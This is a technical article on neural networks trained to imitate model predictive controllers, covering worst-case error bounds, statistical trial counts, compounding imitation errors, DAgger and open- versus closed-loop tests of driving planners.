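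Even an exact fit explains little if the optimisation problem can take any form. Schwan and colleagues cite a result that every continuous piecewise affine function is the solution of some linear program whose data depend on the state. Every ReLU network therefore solves some optimisation problem, even if it drives unsafely. In *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, Löfberg (2026) shows that an MPC with a one-step horizon and every weight equal to one can, with a suitable model, reproduce any system that multiplies its state by a matrix and clips the result. He uses this to prove that no algorithm can decide for every linear MPC whether it is stable. Showing that a network equals some MPC therefore does not establish that it is stable, unless the MPC also has ingredients such as a suitable terminal cost and terminal set.

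Inverse optimal control is a more informative approach because it keeps the model fixed. It starts from a known model and observed behaviour, and searches for a cost that makes the behaviour optimal. Suppose that a command $u$ changes the state from $x$ to $x+u$. The copy $-0.8x$ is then exactly optimal for the one-step cost

$$u^2+4(x+u)^2$$

with no limit at 1. This describes the copy's mistake well: it has learned to balance offset against effort but has not learned the limit.

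The answer is still not unique, because multiplying both weights by ten gives the same commands. The horizon can also be ambiguous. The earlier toy controller plans two steps ahead with equal weights and commands $-0.6x$ up to its limit. A controller that plans one step ahead and weights the remaining offset 1.5 times as heavily as the shift gives identical commands in every state, so no recording of the controller's behaviour could distinguish the two explanations.

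Drummond, Baldivieso-Monasterios and Valmorbida also sketch a way to recover an MPC's cost from a network when the model is known. Their conditions on the cost are inequalities, which many costs could satisfy, and their numerical example tests only the conversion from MPC to network.

For a steering network, a more convincing procedure would be to hold the bicycle model and the horizon fixed, fit a few weights and limits, and then use a mixed-integer program to compute the worst-case error between the fitted MPC and the network. If the error were below a tenth of a degree throughout the region, the weights would reliably summarise the network's steering there. They might show, for instance, that the network penalises lateral offset only half as much as the original MPC, but they would not show that it calculates a plan internally.

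### What a linear car model leaves out

These computations could be applied to lane keeping at a fixed speed, where the bicycle model with small angles is linear, although none of them involves a car. A car drifts sideways at roughly its speed times its heading error in radians, so an error of one degree causes a drift of 26 centimetres per second at 15 metres per second and 52 centimetres per second at 30. If speed can vary, the model contains a product of two variables, speed and heading error, and the MPC's optimality conditions are no longer linear.

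Repeating the computation at 14, 15 and 16 metres per second does not cover the speeds in between. If the reference always plans with the model for 15 metres per second and the network has no speed input, neither command depends on the actual speed, so the worst-case error is the same at every speed. The safety guarantee still depends on speed, because at other speeds the car does not move as the model predicts, and this mismatch uses up part of the margin.

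The small-angle approximation replaces the sine of a heading error with the angle itself, which causes a fairly small error of 0.5 per cent at 10 degrees and 5 per cent at 30. The linear model's treatment of the tyres is a bigger problem because it sets no limit on their sideways force. At 15 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 20 metres requires a lateral acceleration of 11 metres per second squared. Ordinary tyres cannot provide that even on a dry road, but in the model a large enough steering angle produces it.

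At a fixed speed, the slip angles are linear functions of the state and the steering angle, so one can restrict the region to small slip angles without losing exactness. One must then also prove that the car stays in that region. The restriction excludes skids and hard evasive manoeuvres, and ice narrows the region further. We must also exclude the choice between passing an obstacle on the left or the right, because the optimisation then has several local minima and the optimality conditions no longer identify the best plan.

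Adding nonlinear physics directly to the mixed-integer program is possible in principle, but *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which studies neural networks that set the operating points of power grids, reports that the resulting programs are often intractable.

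## Bounding the difference from solved examples when the model is nonlinear

With a nonlinear model, the MPC law no longer consists of flat-sided pieces, so the worst-case error need not lie at a corner that a solver can find. One can still solve the optimisation in many chosen states and compare the solutions with the network's commands. If there is a known limit on how quickly each controller's command can change with the state, a dense enough set of solved examples bounds the error everywhere. Random tests don't need this assumption, but they only bound how often the error is too large.

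### Covering the region with examples

Suppose that every state $x$ in the region lies within a distance $\delta$ of some solved example $x_i$. The difference between the two controllers at $x$ is then at most the sum of three changes: in the network's command between $x$ and $x_i$, from the network's command to the MPC's at $x_i$, and in the MPC's command between $x_i$ and $x$. If $L_{\mathrm{NN}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$ are the Lipschitz constants of the two controllers and $\varepsilon_D$ is the largest error at any example, this gives

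$$|\pi(x)-\kappa(x)|\le\varepsilon_D+(L_{\mathrm{MPC}}+L_{\mathrm{NN}})\,\delta .$$

To keep the error below a permitted value $\varepsilon$, the examples must therefore be dense enough that

$$\delta\le\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_D}{L_{\mathrm{MPC}}+L_{\mathrm{NN}}} .$$

*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* proves this for an MPC law with one Lipschitz constant for the whole region. Alsmeier and colleagues extended the result to laws that are only locally smooth, provided $x_i$ lies in the same smooth neighbourhood as $x$.

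For the two-step toy controller, $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$ is 0.6. Suppose a copy has a Lipschitz constant of 0.7, errs by at most 1 centimetre at the examples and must err by no more than 5 centimetres anywhere. Then $\delta$ is $0.04/1.3$ metres, or 3.1 centimetres, and 33 examples are enough to cover offsets up to a metre on either side.

### Six million examples for a reactor

Alsmeier and colleagues used the method on a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations. The command is the concentration of one feed, between 1 and 1.5 moles per litre, and the robust MPC tolerates an error of 0.05, a tenth of that range. They allowed an error of 0.01 at the examples, estimated $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$ at 3.1531 and limited $L_{\mathrm{NN}}$ to 3.5, which gives

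$$\delta=\frac{0.05-0.01}{3.1531+3.5}\approx0.0060 .$$

In four dimensions, a grid with spacing $\delta$ leaves no state further than $\delta$ from an example. Each concentration ranges from 0.05 to 0.45, so a full grid would have about 67 points along each axis, or 20 million points. Roughly a third of these states are feasible, and the final training set contained 6,417,883 solved problems. Solving them all would take about 37 hours on one processor thread, at the closed-loop tests' average of 20.73 milliseconds per problem.

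The limit on $L_{\mathrm{NN}}$ is rigorous. Each layer of the network can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors bounds the stretch of the whole network. After every training step, Alsmeier and colleagues computed this product and, if it exceeded 3.5, scaled down all the weight matrices by a common factor.

The trained network's largest error at any example was 0.0014, below the 0.01 allowed. Using 0.0014 instead of 0.01 lowers the bound for the whole region from 0.05 to 0.041. The gaps between examples account for 97 per cent of this lower bound.

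In closed loop, the network's error stayed far below the bound. Alsmeier and colleagues ran both controllers from 100 new starting states, some close to the edge of the region, for 160 steps each with identical disturbances. Neither controller broke a limit. Over the 16,000 commands, the network's largest error was 0.00086 and its average error was 0.00005. The network took an average of 0.59 milliseconds per command, and the solver took 20.73. The reactor needs a new command only every 30 seconds, so the solver would have been fast enough too.

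The bound is loose because adding the two Lipschitz constants allows for the worst case, in which the two commands change at their maximum rates in opposite directions between examples. A well-trained network's commands mostly rise and fall with the MPC's. If one could prove that the error changes at a rate of at most 0.5, instead of 6.65, $\delta$ would be 13 times as large and about 200 examples would cover the same region. Training the network would still take more than 200, but the extra examples would not have to form a dense cover.

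*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* trains the network to match the slope of the MPC law as well as its value. The slope at each solved example comes from differentiating the optimality conditions. For a simulated pendulum, this training and a penalty on large weights reduced the network's Lipschitz constant from 384 to 208 and its largest training error from 3.2 to 1.8 newton-metres. But 350 examples were far too few for a useful bound. For the better network, the formula gives a bound of at least 40 newton-metres, while the largest difference along the simulated swing-up was 0.65. The reference had no margin for errors of this kind, and the two networks broke a limit in 47 and 40 per cent of the time steps.

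### More state variables and steeper laws

The number of examples grows roughly as $(R/\delta)^n$, where $R$ is the width of the region and $n$ the number of state variables. The reactor has four state variables, so squaring its count gives a rough figure for eight, about $4\times10^{13}$. At 20.73 milliseconds each, solving them would take 27,000 years on one thread. A plain grid would need 16 times as many examples, because the middle of a cell is further from its corners in eight dimensions than in four.

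None of these studies covers a car. Sampling the four state variables of lane keeping would be manageable, but the MPC's steering also depends on the previous steering angle and the road ahead. Even if a single number described the road, the problem would have six dimensions and need about 16 billion examples at the sampling density used for the reactor. The MPC of Vu and colleagues describes the road with ten curvature samples, although the examples would need to cover only realistic roads.

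A steep control law also increases the number of examples the cover needs. For a vertical drone with only two state variables, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$ at about 20 and set $L_{\mathrm{NN}}$ at 25. Of the permitted thrust error of 3 newtons, they reserved 2 for the error at the examples. That left $\delta=1/45$, or about 0.022, and the cover contained 1,231,052 examples. They suggest dividing the region into parts with separate Lipschitz constants, so that one steep area does not determine the density of examples everywhere.

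### Estimates inside the certificate

The reactor result is weaker than a proof because some of the quantities it depends on are estimated from samples. To estimate $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$, Alsmeier and colleagues measured the slope of the control law at 10,000 states and took the largest value. That value can be lower than the true maximum, for instance if the law is steep only in a narrow strip of states where a limit becomes active.

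The calculation leaves some room for an underestimate of $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$. Because the network fitted the examples more closely than required, the error stays below 0.05 for any $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$ up to 4.59, 45 per cent above the estimate. This margin does not help where the control law jumps, because the slope there has no upper limit.

They also estimated the invariant set, using a grid with a spacing of 0.02, more than three times the spacing of the final cover. All 16,000 states in the closed-loop test stayed inside the estimated set. But the safety argument requires the system to stay in the set under every permitted error and disturbance, and a set that looks invariant on a coarse grid may contain states between the grid points from which the system can leave. The model's constants $L_x$ and $L_u$, which determine how much the design tightens the limits, are also numerical estimates.

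### Testing random trajectories

Hertneck and colleagues validate the network statistically, without needing a Lipschitz constant for either controller. They draw a random feasible starting state, let the network control the simulated system, and solve the MPC problem at every state it visits. The trial succeeds if the error stays within the permitted bound until the system reaches the terminal set, where a simple controller that is proven stable takes over. The robust design ensures that a successful trajectory also satisfies the constraints.

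Suppose that a fraction $\hat\mu$ of $n$ independent trials succeeds, while the true probability of success is $\mu$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge t\big)\le2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives $t=\sqrt{\ln(200)/(2n)}$, so $\mu$ is at least $\hat\mu-t$ with 99 per cent confidence. Their example uses a different reactor, with two state variables, and 99.87 per cent of 34,980 trajectories succeeded. The margin $t$ is 0.0087, so at least 99.0 per cent of all trajectories from such starting states should succeed.

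That result only just reaches the target of 99 per cent, and the procedure lets the engineer add trials until it does. The stated confidence holds only if the number of trials is fixed in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first success makes an inadequate network more likely to pass. The conclusion is probably still safe in this case, since only about 45 trajectories failed. For a fixed number of trials, the exact binomial distribution would put the failure rate below 0.19 per cent, less than a fifth of what Hoeffding's inequality allows.

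*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* applies the same test to a power tool. In 97.99 per cent of 35,000 simulated trajectories, the network's outputs stayed within 2 per cent of the output range from the MPC's. Subtracting the margin of 0.87 points leaves 97.12 per cent, just above the required 97. The test shows that the network imitates the MPC closely, but not that it is safe, because the 2 per cent tolerance does not come from a robust design and the MPC's limits on the state are soft. On the real tool, the angle between hammer and spindle at impact settled near 0.16 radians instead of 0.2, probably because the model differed from the hardware. The simulations could not have revealed this because both controllers ran on the same model.

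The robust design can reserve part of its margin for such differences. According to the review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a later version of the method uses a robust MPC that tolerates model errors. It tests whether the approximation stays within the mismatch that the design permits. This version worked on a real robot arm, using a simplified model of the arm with eight states and four commands.

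### How many trials are enough

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, and it is wasteful when nearly every trial succeeds. To show with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of trajectories fail, $t$ must be at most 0.01 even if no trial fails, which requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln200}{2\times0.01^2}\approx26{,}500 .$$

The binomial distribution gives the same assurance with far fewer trials. If 1 per cent of trajectories failed, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ trials would be $0.99^n$, which drops below 0.01 at $n=459$. A few failures are also acceptable if the number of trials is larger. For a failure rate $\theta$ and up to $k$ failures, the condition is

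$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom ni\theta^i(1-\theta)^{n-i}\le0.01 .$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Hoeffding, no failures | Binomial, no failures | Binomial, up to 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26,500 | 460 | 1,310 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 million | 4,600 | 13,100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 265 trillion | 46 million | 131 million |

For a car, each of 46 million clean trials might be a ten-second drive with ten commands per second. Checking every command would mean solving 4.6 billion problems. At the reactor's 20.73 milliseconds each, this would take three years on one processor thread, or about a day on a thousand. The number of state variables affects this total only through the time per solution, so random testing remains possible for problems where a dense cover is infeasible.

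However, the result applies only to the distribution the trials were drawn from. If the car starts in some part of the region 20 times as often in real use as in the trials, a 1 per cent failure rate in the trials could mean 20 per cent in use. Hertneck and colleagues drew their starting states uniformly, which is convenient for a reactor but does not resemble real traffic.

*Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg, Alamo and Lucia, 2019) extends the binomial test to results other than pass and fail. For instance, one could simulate 1,310 drives, record the largest lateral offset in each, and discard the five largest of these. If the next largest is 42 centimetres, we can be 99 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of drives exceed it. Karg and colleagues developed the method for a simulated kite that tows a boat, with noisy measurements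 and random wind. Each trial includes a starting state and a complete sequence of disturbances.

Their formula also covers testing several networks on the same trials and choosing the best. If $M$ networks are tested and none fails, about $100\ln(100M)$ trials are enough to bound the failure rate at 1 per cent. Ten networks need 691 trials, compared with 461 for one. An engineer who chooses among ten networks after only 461 trials has a less reliable result than the stated confidence suggests.

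### Training and checking in turn

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, build such repeated attempts into the design. They train a network on the solutions of a tightened MPC and test it on random trajectories. If the result falls short of the target, they add trials, and if that does not help, they enlarge the network or the training set and start again. A network that passes must also pass a second test on fresh trajectories, which guards against it passing only because it was checked repeatedly. They count a trajectory as a failure if the MPC problem becomes infeasible along the way, so difficult cases stay in the statistics.

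Yu and colleagues replace Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a smaller margin when the results vary little. Their example is an unstable benchmark system with two state variables, a command between −2 and 2, and a permitted error of only 0.00026. After training on about six million examples, the network stayed within this error on 90.95 per cent of 100,000 trajectories. At 99.999 per cent confidence, the true rate is at least 90.47 per cent by the Bernstein inequality and 90.17 per cent by Hoeffding's, both above the target of 90 per cent. With 10,000 trajectories, neither bound would have reached the target. Because each trajectory either passes or fails, the binomial distribution would give a slightly higher bound than either inequality, about 90.56 per cent.

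So up to 9.5 per cent of trajectories might exceed the permitted error, which is a poor result for a safety test. But when Yu and colleagues ran the network from 500,000 random starting states, with a simple linear controller taking over near the target, every trajectory converged and none broke a limit. The rate of violations is therefore below 1 in 43,000, again with 99.999 per cent confidence.

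The two results differ so much because staying within the permitted error is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The permitted error comes from worst-case sums that ignore feedback corrections. Yu and colleagues also compare all five commands in the network's plan with the MPC's, although only the first moves the system. A network may therefore fail the agreement test and still be safe. The direct test covers only the simulated conditions, which included no disturbances. Some trajectories passed within 0.000015 of a state limit, so a small gust or measurement error might have pushed them over it.

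### Bounding the cost gap piece by piece

Wang and colleagues combine sampling with a deterministic calculation to bound the cost gap, measured here as the cost of the network's whole plan minus the lowest possible cost. Their stability argument holds if this gap is at most $\eta\lVert x\rVert^2+\beta$. The method therefore needs an upper limit on the plan's cost and a lower limit on the lowest possible cost throughout a region of starting states.

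For the lower limit, they replace the nonlinear model with convex inequalities that every real trajectory satisfies. The relaxed problem also admits some impossible trajectories, so its lowest cost is at or below the true optimum. A solver can find that lowest cost reliably because every local minimum of a convex problem is global. In their water-tank example, the outflow depends on the square root of the water level. Between levels of 4 and 16, the square root lies above the straight line that joins its end values, 2 and 4. At a level of 9, the relaxation therefore permits any value between 2.83, on the line, and the correct value of 3. Splitting the range at 9 gives two lines that both pass through the correct value there, and the relaxation also fits more closely elsewhere.

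Wang and colleagues repeat such splits at different steps of the plan and solve the relaxed problem again for each piece. They stop splitting a piece once its bound is small enough. This method, called branch and bound, is deterministic, so the lower limit on the optimal cost always holds.

The upper limit on the cost of the network's plan comes from samples. In each part of the region, the method fits a linear function that lies above the plan's cost at 165 random states and as close as possible to it on average over a second set of states. With 99 per cent confidence, the function lies above the cost in at least 95 per cent of that part. For a function chosen in advance, 90 samples would be enough, but fitting this function's three adjustable numbers to the samples raises the requirement to 165. If the resulting bound on the gap is too large, the method divides that part of the region into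 four and starts again in each.

After 200 rounds with $\eta=0.7$, the bound on $\beta$ was zero over much of the region, but it stayed positive near the target, where the allowance $\eta\lVert x\rVert^2$ is close to zero. Larger values of $\eta$ gave much smaller bounds on where the system settles, but weaken the guaranteed rate of convergence. With the paper's stage cost, the guaranteed decrease per step at $\eta=0.9$ is one fifth of that at $\eta=0.5$.

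The 99 per cent confidence applies to each part of the region separately. Over 200 rounds, each with its own samples, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be much higher than 1 per cent. Raising the samples per round from 165 to 289 would give 99 per cent confidence in all 200 limits together, with little extra computation.

Each limit may leave out 5 per cent of states however many samples are used, but the closed-loop guarantee allows no exceptions, as Wang and colleagues warn. The excluded states could lie close to the target, where the system spends most of its time. Replacing the sampled linear functions with proven upper limits would remove these exceptions, and the rest of the calculation could stay the same.

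The certificate also applies only to the network with its numerical correction, which takes 1.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.04 for the network alone and 140 for the full solver.

### Single states and whole trajectories

A test of single states draws states at random and compares the two commands in each. It takes little computation, and every comparison counts as an independent trial, but the result is hard to relate to whole drives. Suppose the error is too large in 1 per cent of states. A ten-second drive with ten commands per second passes through 100 states. If these were independent draws from the same distribution, only 37 per cent of drives would avoid the bad states. But the states in a drive depend on one another and follow a different distribution, so the effect of the bad states depends on where they lie. They do no harm if no drive reaches them, but nearly every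 drive meets them if they are around the lane centre.

Testing whole trajectories weights states by how often the learned policy reaches them, but each trajectory counts as only one trial, however many commands it contains. The 16,000 commands in the reactor test came from 100 trajectories, about eight of which started from deliberately chosen states. Without the coverage argument, 92 random trials without a failure show only, with 99 per cent confidence, that fewer than 5 per cent of trajectories fail.

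A trajectory test also covers only a finite time. Once the reactor of Hertneck and colleagues reaches its terminal set, the simple controller keeps it safe from then on, so a successful trial covers all later time. A car on a real road keeps meeting new bends, so each trial has to draw a random stretch of road as well as a starting state, and a clean ten-second trial does not cover the driving after it. One can chain trials to cover a longer drive if the car ends each stretch in states distributed like the starting states. An hour of driving consists of 360 ten-second stretches, so a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per stretch allows up to one failure in about 28,000 hours.

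## States that the learned policy reaches through its own errors

The simplest way to compare the two controllers is to record the MPC driving and check the network's command in every recorded state. The MPC keeps the car near the lane centre, so the recording contains only states close to it. When the network drives, its errors move the car to other states, which its training examples may not have covered.

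If a copy holds the car half a degree off the lane direction at 20 metres per second, the car drifts sideways at 0.17 metres per second. With 85 centimetres of room on each side, the car crosses the line after about five seconds unless the copy has learned to steer back. If the copy turns the car back by one degree for every metre of offset, the drift stops at 50 centimetres. At five degrees per metre, it stops at 10 centimetres. Recordings of the MPC contain little information about this response if the MPC never lets the offset exceed a few centimetres.

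For an extreme case in the toy problem, suppose a side wind pushes the car one centimetre to the left at every step. The MPC removes 60 per cent of the offset at each step, so the car settles 1.7 centimetres off centre, with a steady command of one centimetre to the right. A copy that always commands zero is therefore wrong by at most one centimetre on the recording of the MPC's drive. When the copy drives, the wind carries the car 50 centimetres off centre in 50 steps. The MPC would command 30 centimetres there, so the copy's error is 30 times as large as any on the recording.

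### How fast the errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell published the classic bound on this effect in 2010. Suppose that, in the states the reference visits, the copy chooses a wrong command with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and the drive lasts $T$ steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into unfamiliar states and every step from then on costs 1. The expected extra cost is then at most

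$$\varepsilon\,\big[T+(T-1)+\dots+1\big]=\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\,T(T+1),$$

which roughly quadruples when the drive becomes twice as long. For a one-minute drive with ten commands per second and one mistake per 10,000 commands, the bound is 18. If the copy always recovered within ten steps, each mistake would cost at most 10, and the bound would be 0.6 and grow only linearly.

This bound treats each command as either right or wrong, which does not suit a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that a network can approximate a continuous control law very closely and still almost never output exactly the right number, in which case $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound is useless.

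They also prove that errors can grow much faster than quadratically. For some control problems, the error in driving over $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the achievable error on the reference's own drives, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the copy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is 131 after 100 steps and more than 17,000 after 200. The result holds even when the system is stable both without control and under the reference. It assumes that the learner receives only recorded drives and does not know how the system responds to commands, that the copy is smooth, and that any randomness in the copy's commands does not depend on the state.

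The proof uses two systems, each with two state variables and its own reference controller. In the relevant part of the recordings, the first variable stays at zero and the two systems behave identically, so the recordings contain no information about how either reference would correct an offset in that variable. Let $a$ be the learned policy's command per unit of offset. With one choice of constants, each step multiplies the offset by $1.5+a$ in one system and by $a-0.875$ in the other. For any $a$, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of about 1.19 or more, so a small initial error grows exponentially in that system. Without control, the first system is stable only because its variables are coupled, and the reference's commands cancel that coupling. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a problem of this kind, the error on held-out recordings fell during training while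 the error in driving rose.

If the system may be unstable without control, the error can double at every step, whatever kind of policy the learner chooses. A car in a lane is a milder case, since an uncorrected heading error makes its offset grow steadily but not exponentially.

An engineer who copies an MPC does not have to accept these assumptions. The model is known and the solver can provide a command in any feasible state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the copy itself keeps the system stable, the extra cost is at most

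$$\frac{C\,(2+L)}{1-\rho}$$

times the total command error on the reference's drives. Here $L$ is the copy's Lipschitz constant, and the effect of a disturbance after $n$ steps is at most $C\rho^n$ times its original size. With $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L=2$, the factor is 40 for a drive of any length.

Sufficiently varied recordings also prevent the exponential growth. One way to obtain them is to add random noise to the MPC's commands while recording, so that the data include corrections from many states. The random states in the MathWorks example serve a similar purpose.

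A uniform error bound with a robust reference avoids this problem because it covers every state in the invariant set, including those that only the copy reaches. In the toy problem, the copy that always commands zero would fail this check because its worst-case error is 30 centimetres.

### Asking the MPC about the copy's own drives

Without a uniform bound, the engineer can collect training examples from the states that the copy reaches. The standard method is dataset aggregation (DAgger), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. With an MPC as the reference, it works as follows.

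1. The MPC drives, and the engineer trains a first network on the recorded commands.
2. The network drives, and the car records the states it reaches.
3. The solver computes what the MPC would have commanded in each of those states. The car does not execute these commands.
4. The engineer adds the new examples to the old ones, retrains the network on all of them and returns to step 2.

In the toy problem, the copy that always commands zero reaches offsets of up to 50 centimetres on its first drive, and each offset becomes a training example with the right correction. Later drives contain few large offsets because the retrained network stays near the centre. A network trained only on the latest drive could lose its response to large offsets, so the old examples stay in the training set.

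Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, explain the benefit for continuous commands with two bounds. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive and $e$ the approximation error, then

$$J(\pi)-J(\kappa)\le C_\pi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\kappa}\,|e(x_t)|
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
J(\pi)-J(\kappa)\le C_\kappa\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\pi}\,|e(x_t)| .$$

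The first sum averages the error over the reference's drives, and the second averages it over the copy's drives. The constant $C_\pi$ limits how much a unit change in one command can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the copy stays in control, and $C_\kappa$ is the corresponding limit for the reference. Training on recorded drives reduces the first sum, but the copy may never recover from an error, so $C_\pi$ may grow with the length of the drive and the extra cost can grow quadratically with it. DAgger reduces the second sum, whose constant depends on how well the reference recovers. If the MPC recovers quickly from any single wrong command, the extra cost grows only linearly.

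Pan and colleagues tested this on a real one-fifth-scale car on an oval dirt track about three metres wide. The MPC used satellite positioning and inertial sensors that cost more than $6,000. The network received only a camera image and the wheel speeds, and set steering and throttle 50 times a second. In the DAgger drives, the MPC issued 60 per cent of the commands in the first round and about 21 per cent in the third, and the network issued the rest. The table gives averages over three one-minute test drives.

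| Training | Examples | Share of drive completed | Average speed (m/s) | Steering error | Throttle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC's drives only | 3,000 | 100% | 4.97 | 0.092 | 0.124 |
| MPC's drives only | 6,000 | 51% | 6.02 | 0.162 | 0.055 |
| MPC's drives only | 9,000 | 53% | 5.79 | 0.193 | 0.071 |
| MPC's drives only | 12,000 | 69% | 5.95 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| DAgger, 1 round | 6,000 | 100% | 6.02 | 0.112 | 0.067 |
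| DAgger, 2 rounds | 9,000 | 100% | 5.89 | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| DAgger, 3 rounds | 12,000 | 100% | 6.07 | 0.073 | 0.055 |

When trained on equal numbers of examples, every DAgger network finished its drives and none of the others did. Pan and colleagues describe one crash in which the network hit the track boundary in an area that the MPC's recordings rarely covered. Three drives per network are too few to rank the networks that failed to finish, but the difference between the two methods is consistent.

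The first two rows also show how an average can mislead. Both networks had a combined error of 0.108, but one drove for the full minute each time and the other lasted only about half a minute on average. The successful one steered more accurately and drove more slowly.

*A Fast Integrated Planning and Control Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2017) also used DAgger to learn from a long-horizon MPC. It avoided camera images partly because large image networks take hours or days to train, too long for repeated retraining. In the more recent experiment by Vu and colleagues, DAgger reduced the lateral error of all three policies, and the MPC also took over whenever the car violated preset conditions. Taking over protects the vehicle, but the data then lacks states beyond the takeover point unless a simulator supplies them.

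### When the reference has no good answer

DAgger assumes that the reference can recover from the learned policy's errors. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, checked this for a camera-based driving model in simulation, with a rule-based expert instead of an MPC. They simulated the expert's proposed response from states shortly before a collision, and the car still crashed in about 30 per cent of them. The expert kept to a fixed route and mostly just braked, even when only a swerve would have helped. It also reacted to things that were not visible to the model's camera.

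Zhong and colleagues let the expert consider swerves, restricted its view to what was in the model's view, and had it take over while a collision was still avoidable. Retraining on the resulting data doubled the model's score on long simulated routes from 22 to 44. An MPC with soft limits can have the same weakness, because DAgger also trains the policy to copy the MPC's commands in states where every plan breaks a limit.

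How the car gets into an unfamiliar state also matters. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) retrained an open-source lane-keeping model to turn at junctions. It passed 19 per cent of simulated turns before training, 51 per cent after training on human drives and 76 per cent after DAgger. Without the examples from its own drives, it lost between 9 and 15 percentage points on three benchmarks. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the same group, also found that the gain nearly disappeared without such examples.

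Gao, Gao and colleagues then pushed the car off its line in simulation and trained the model on the car's return. The retrained model recovered from pushes in 23 of 27 turns, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without the new data. But the new data did not improve performance on unperturbed turns on any benchmark, and on one the pass rate fell by 17 percentage points. The retrained model relied more on the navigation route, which on one benchmark lay metres away from the lane at corners. The comparison used one training run of each kind. The same training may work better for a policy that copies MPC and has only a handful of inputs, because displaced states are much easier to cover for such a policy than for a camera model.

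### Scores on recorded drives

Most evidence that tests on recorded drives are poor predictors of real driving performance comes from planners that imitate people, so the reference is a human drive rather than an MPC. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded situation and proposes a trajectory, which is compared with the human's. The car never follows the proposed trajectory, so an error cannot affect the next input.

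*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for following a lane and keeping a distance | 38 | 76 | 77 |
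| PDM-Open, a small network that predicts the human's path | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 proposals and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds learned corrections to PDM-Closed | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The network had the best open-loop score and the worst closed-loop scores. In one example, it started to extrapolate its own errors after half a second of simulated driving and eventually left the road. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, cautions that the simulated traffic follows a rule similar to the Intelligent Driver Model and may favour that model. This can explain little of the difference, because the Intelligent Driver Model scored almost as well in recorded traffic.

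Part of the reversal arises because the open-loop score penalises a planner for choosing a different lane from the human's, even if it drives well there. The score also counts the part of each plan after the first two seconds, which the simulated car doesn't use. The hybrid planner's learned corrections change only that later part, and they doubled the score from 42 to 84 without affecting the driving.

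Newer open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving better. NAVSIM simulates each proposed trajectory for four seconds and scores it on collisions, progress and whether it stays on the road. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Distance from the human's path was a poor predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners (−1 would be ideal). The NAVSIM score was much better, at 0.90 across eight planners, although the planner ranked third on NAVSIM came fifth in closed loop.

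A score that ranks planners well can still miss a serious weakness they share. Gao and colleagues tested four leading models, which succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's turns but passed between 9 and 68 per cent on three closed-loop benchmarks, even under a more lenient rule. For one model, they also measured the effect of the change in states directly. Its path strayed more than half a metre from the human driver's in 2 to 3 per cent of frames when it planned from the human's positions inside junctions, and in 12 per cent when it planned from positions it had reached itself.

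Some causes of the gap matter less for a network that copies MPC. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points to planned trajectories that score well but are hard for the car's controller to follow. A network that outputs the steering angle directly avoids this problem. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the change in states first among the structural causes, and this cause applies to any copy.

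### Which states a comparison needs

The most important test states are those the copy reaches when it drives, and the MPC must be solved in each one. The roads must be new, because after DAgger the states from earlier drives are training data. The final network must also do the driving, because each retraining changes which states the car reaches. The test should include failed drives up to the last state where the solver still finds a plan. Pan and colleagues' training data excluded drives that were about to crash, and a test that did the same would omit the states where the copy is weakest.

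States from the MPC's drives are still useful as a baseline. If the copy's error is much larger on its own drives than on the MPC's, the copy is leaving the region its training covered. In the toy problem, this comparison exposes the copy that always commands zero.

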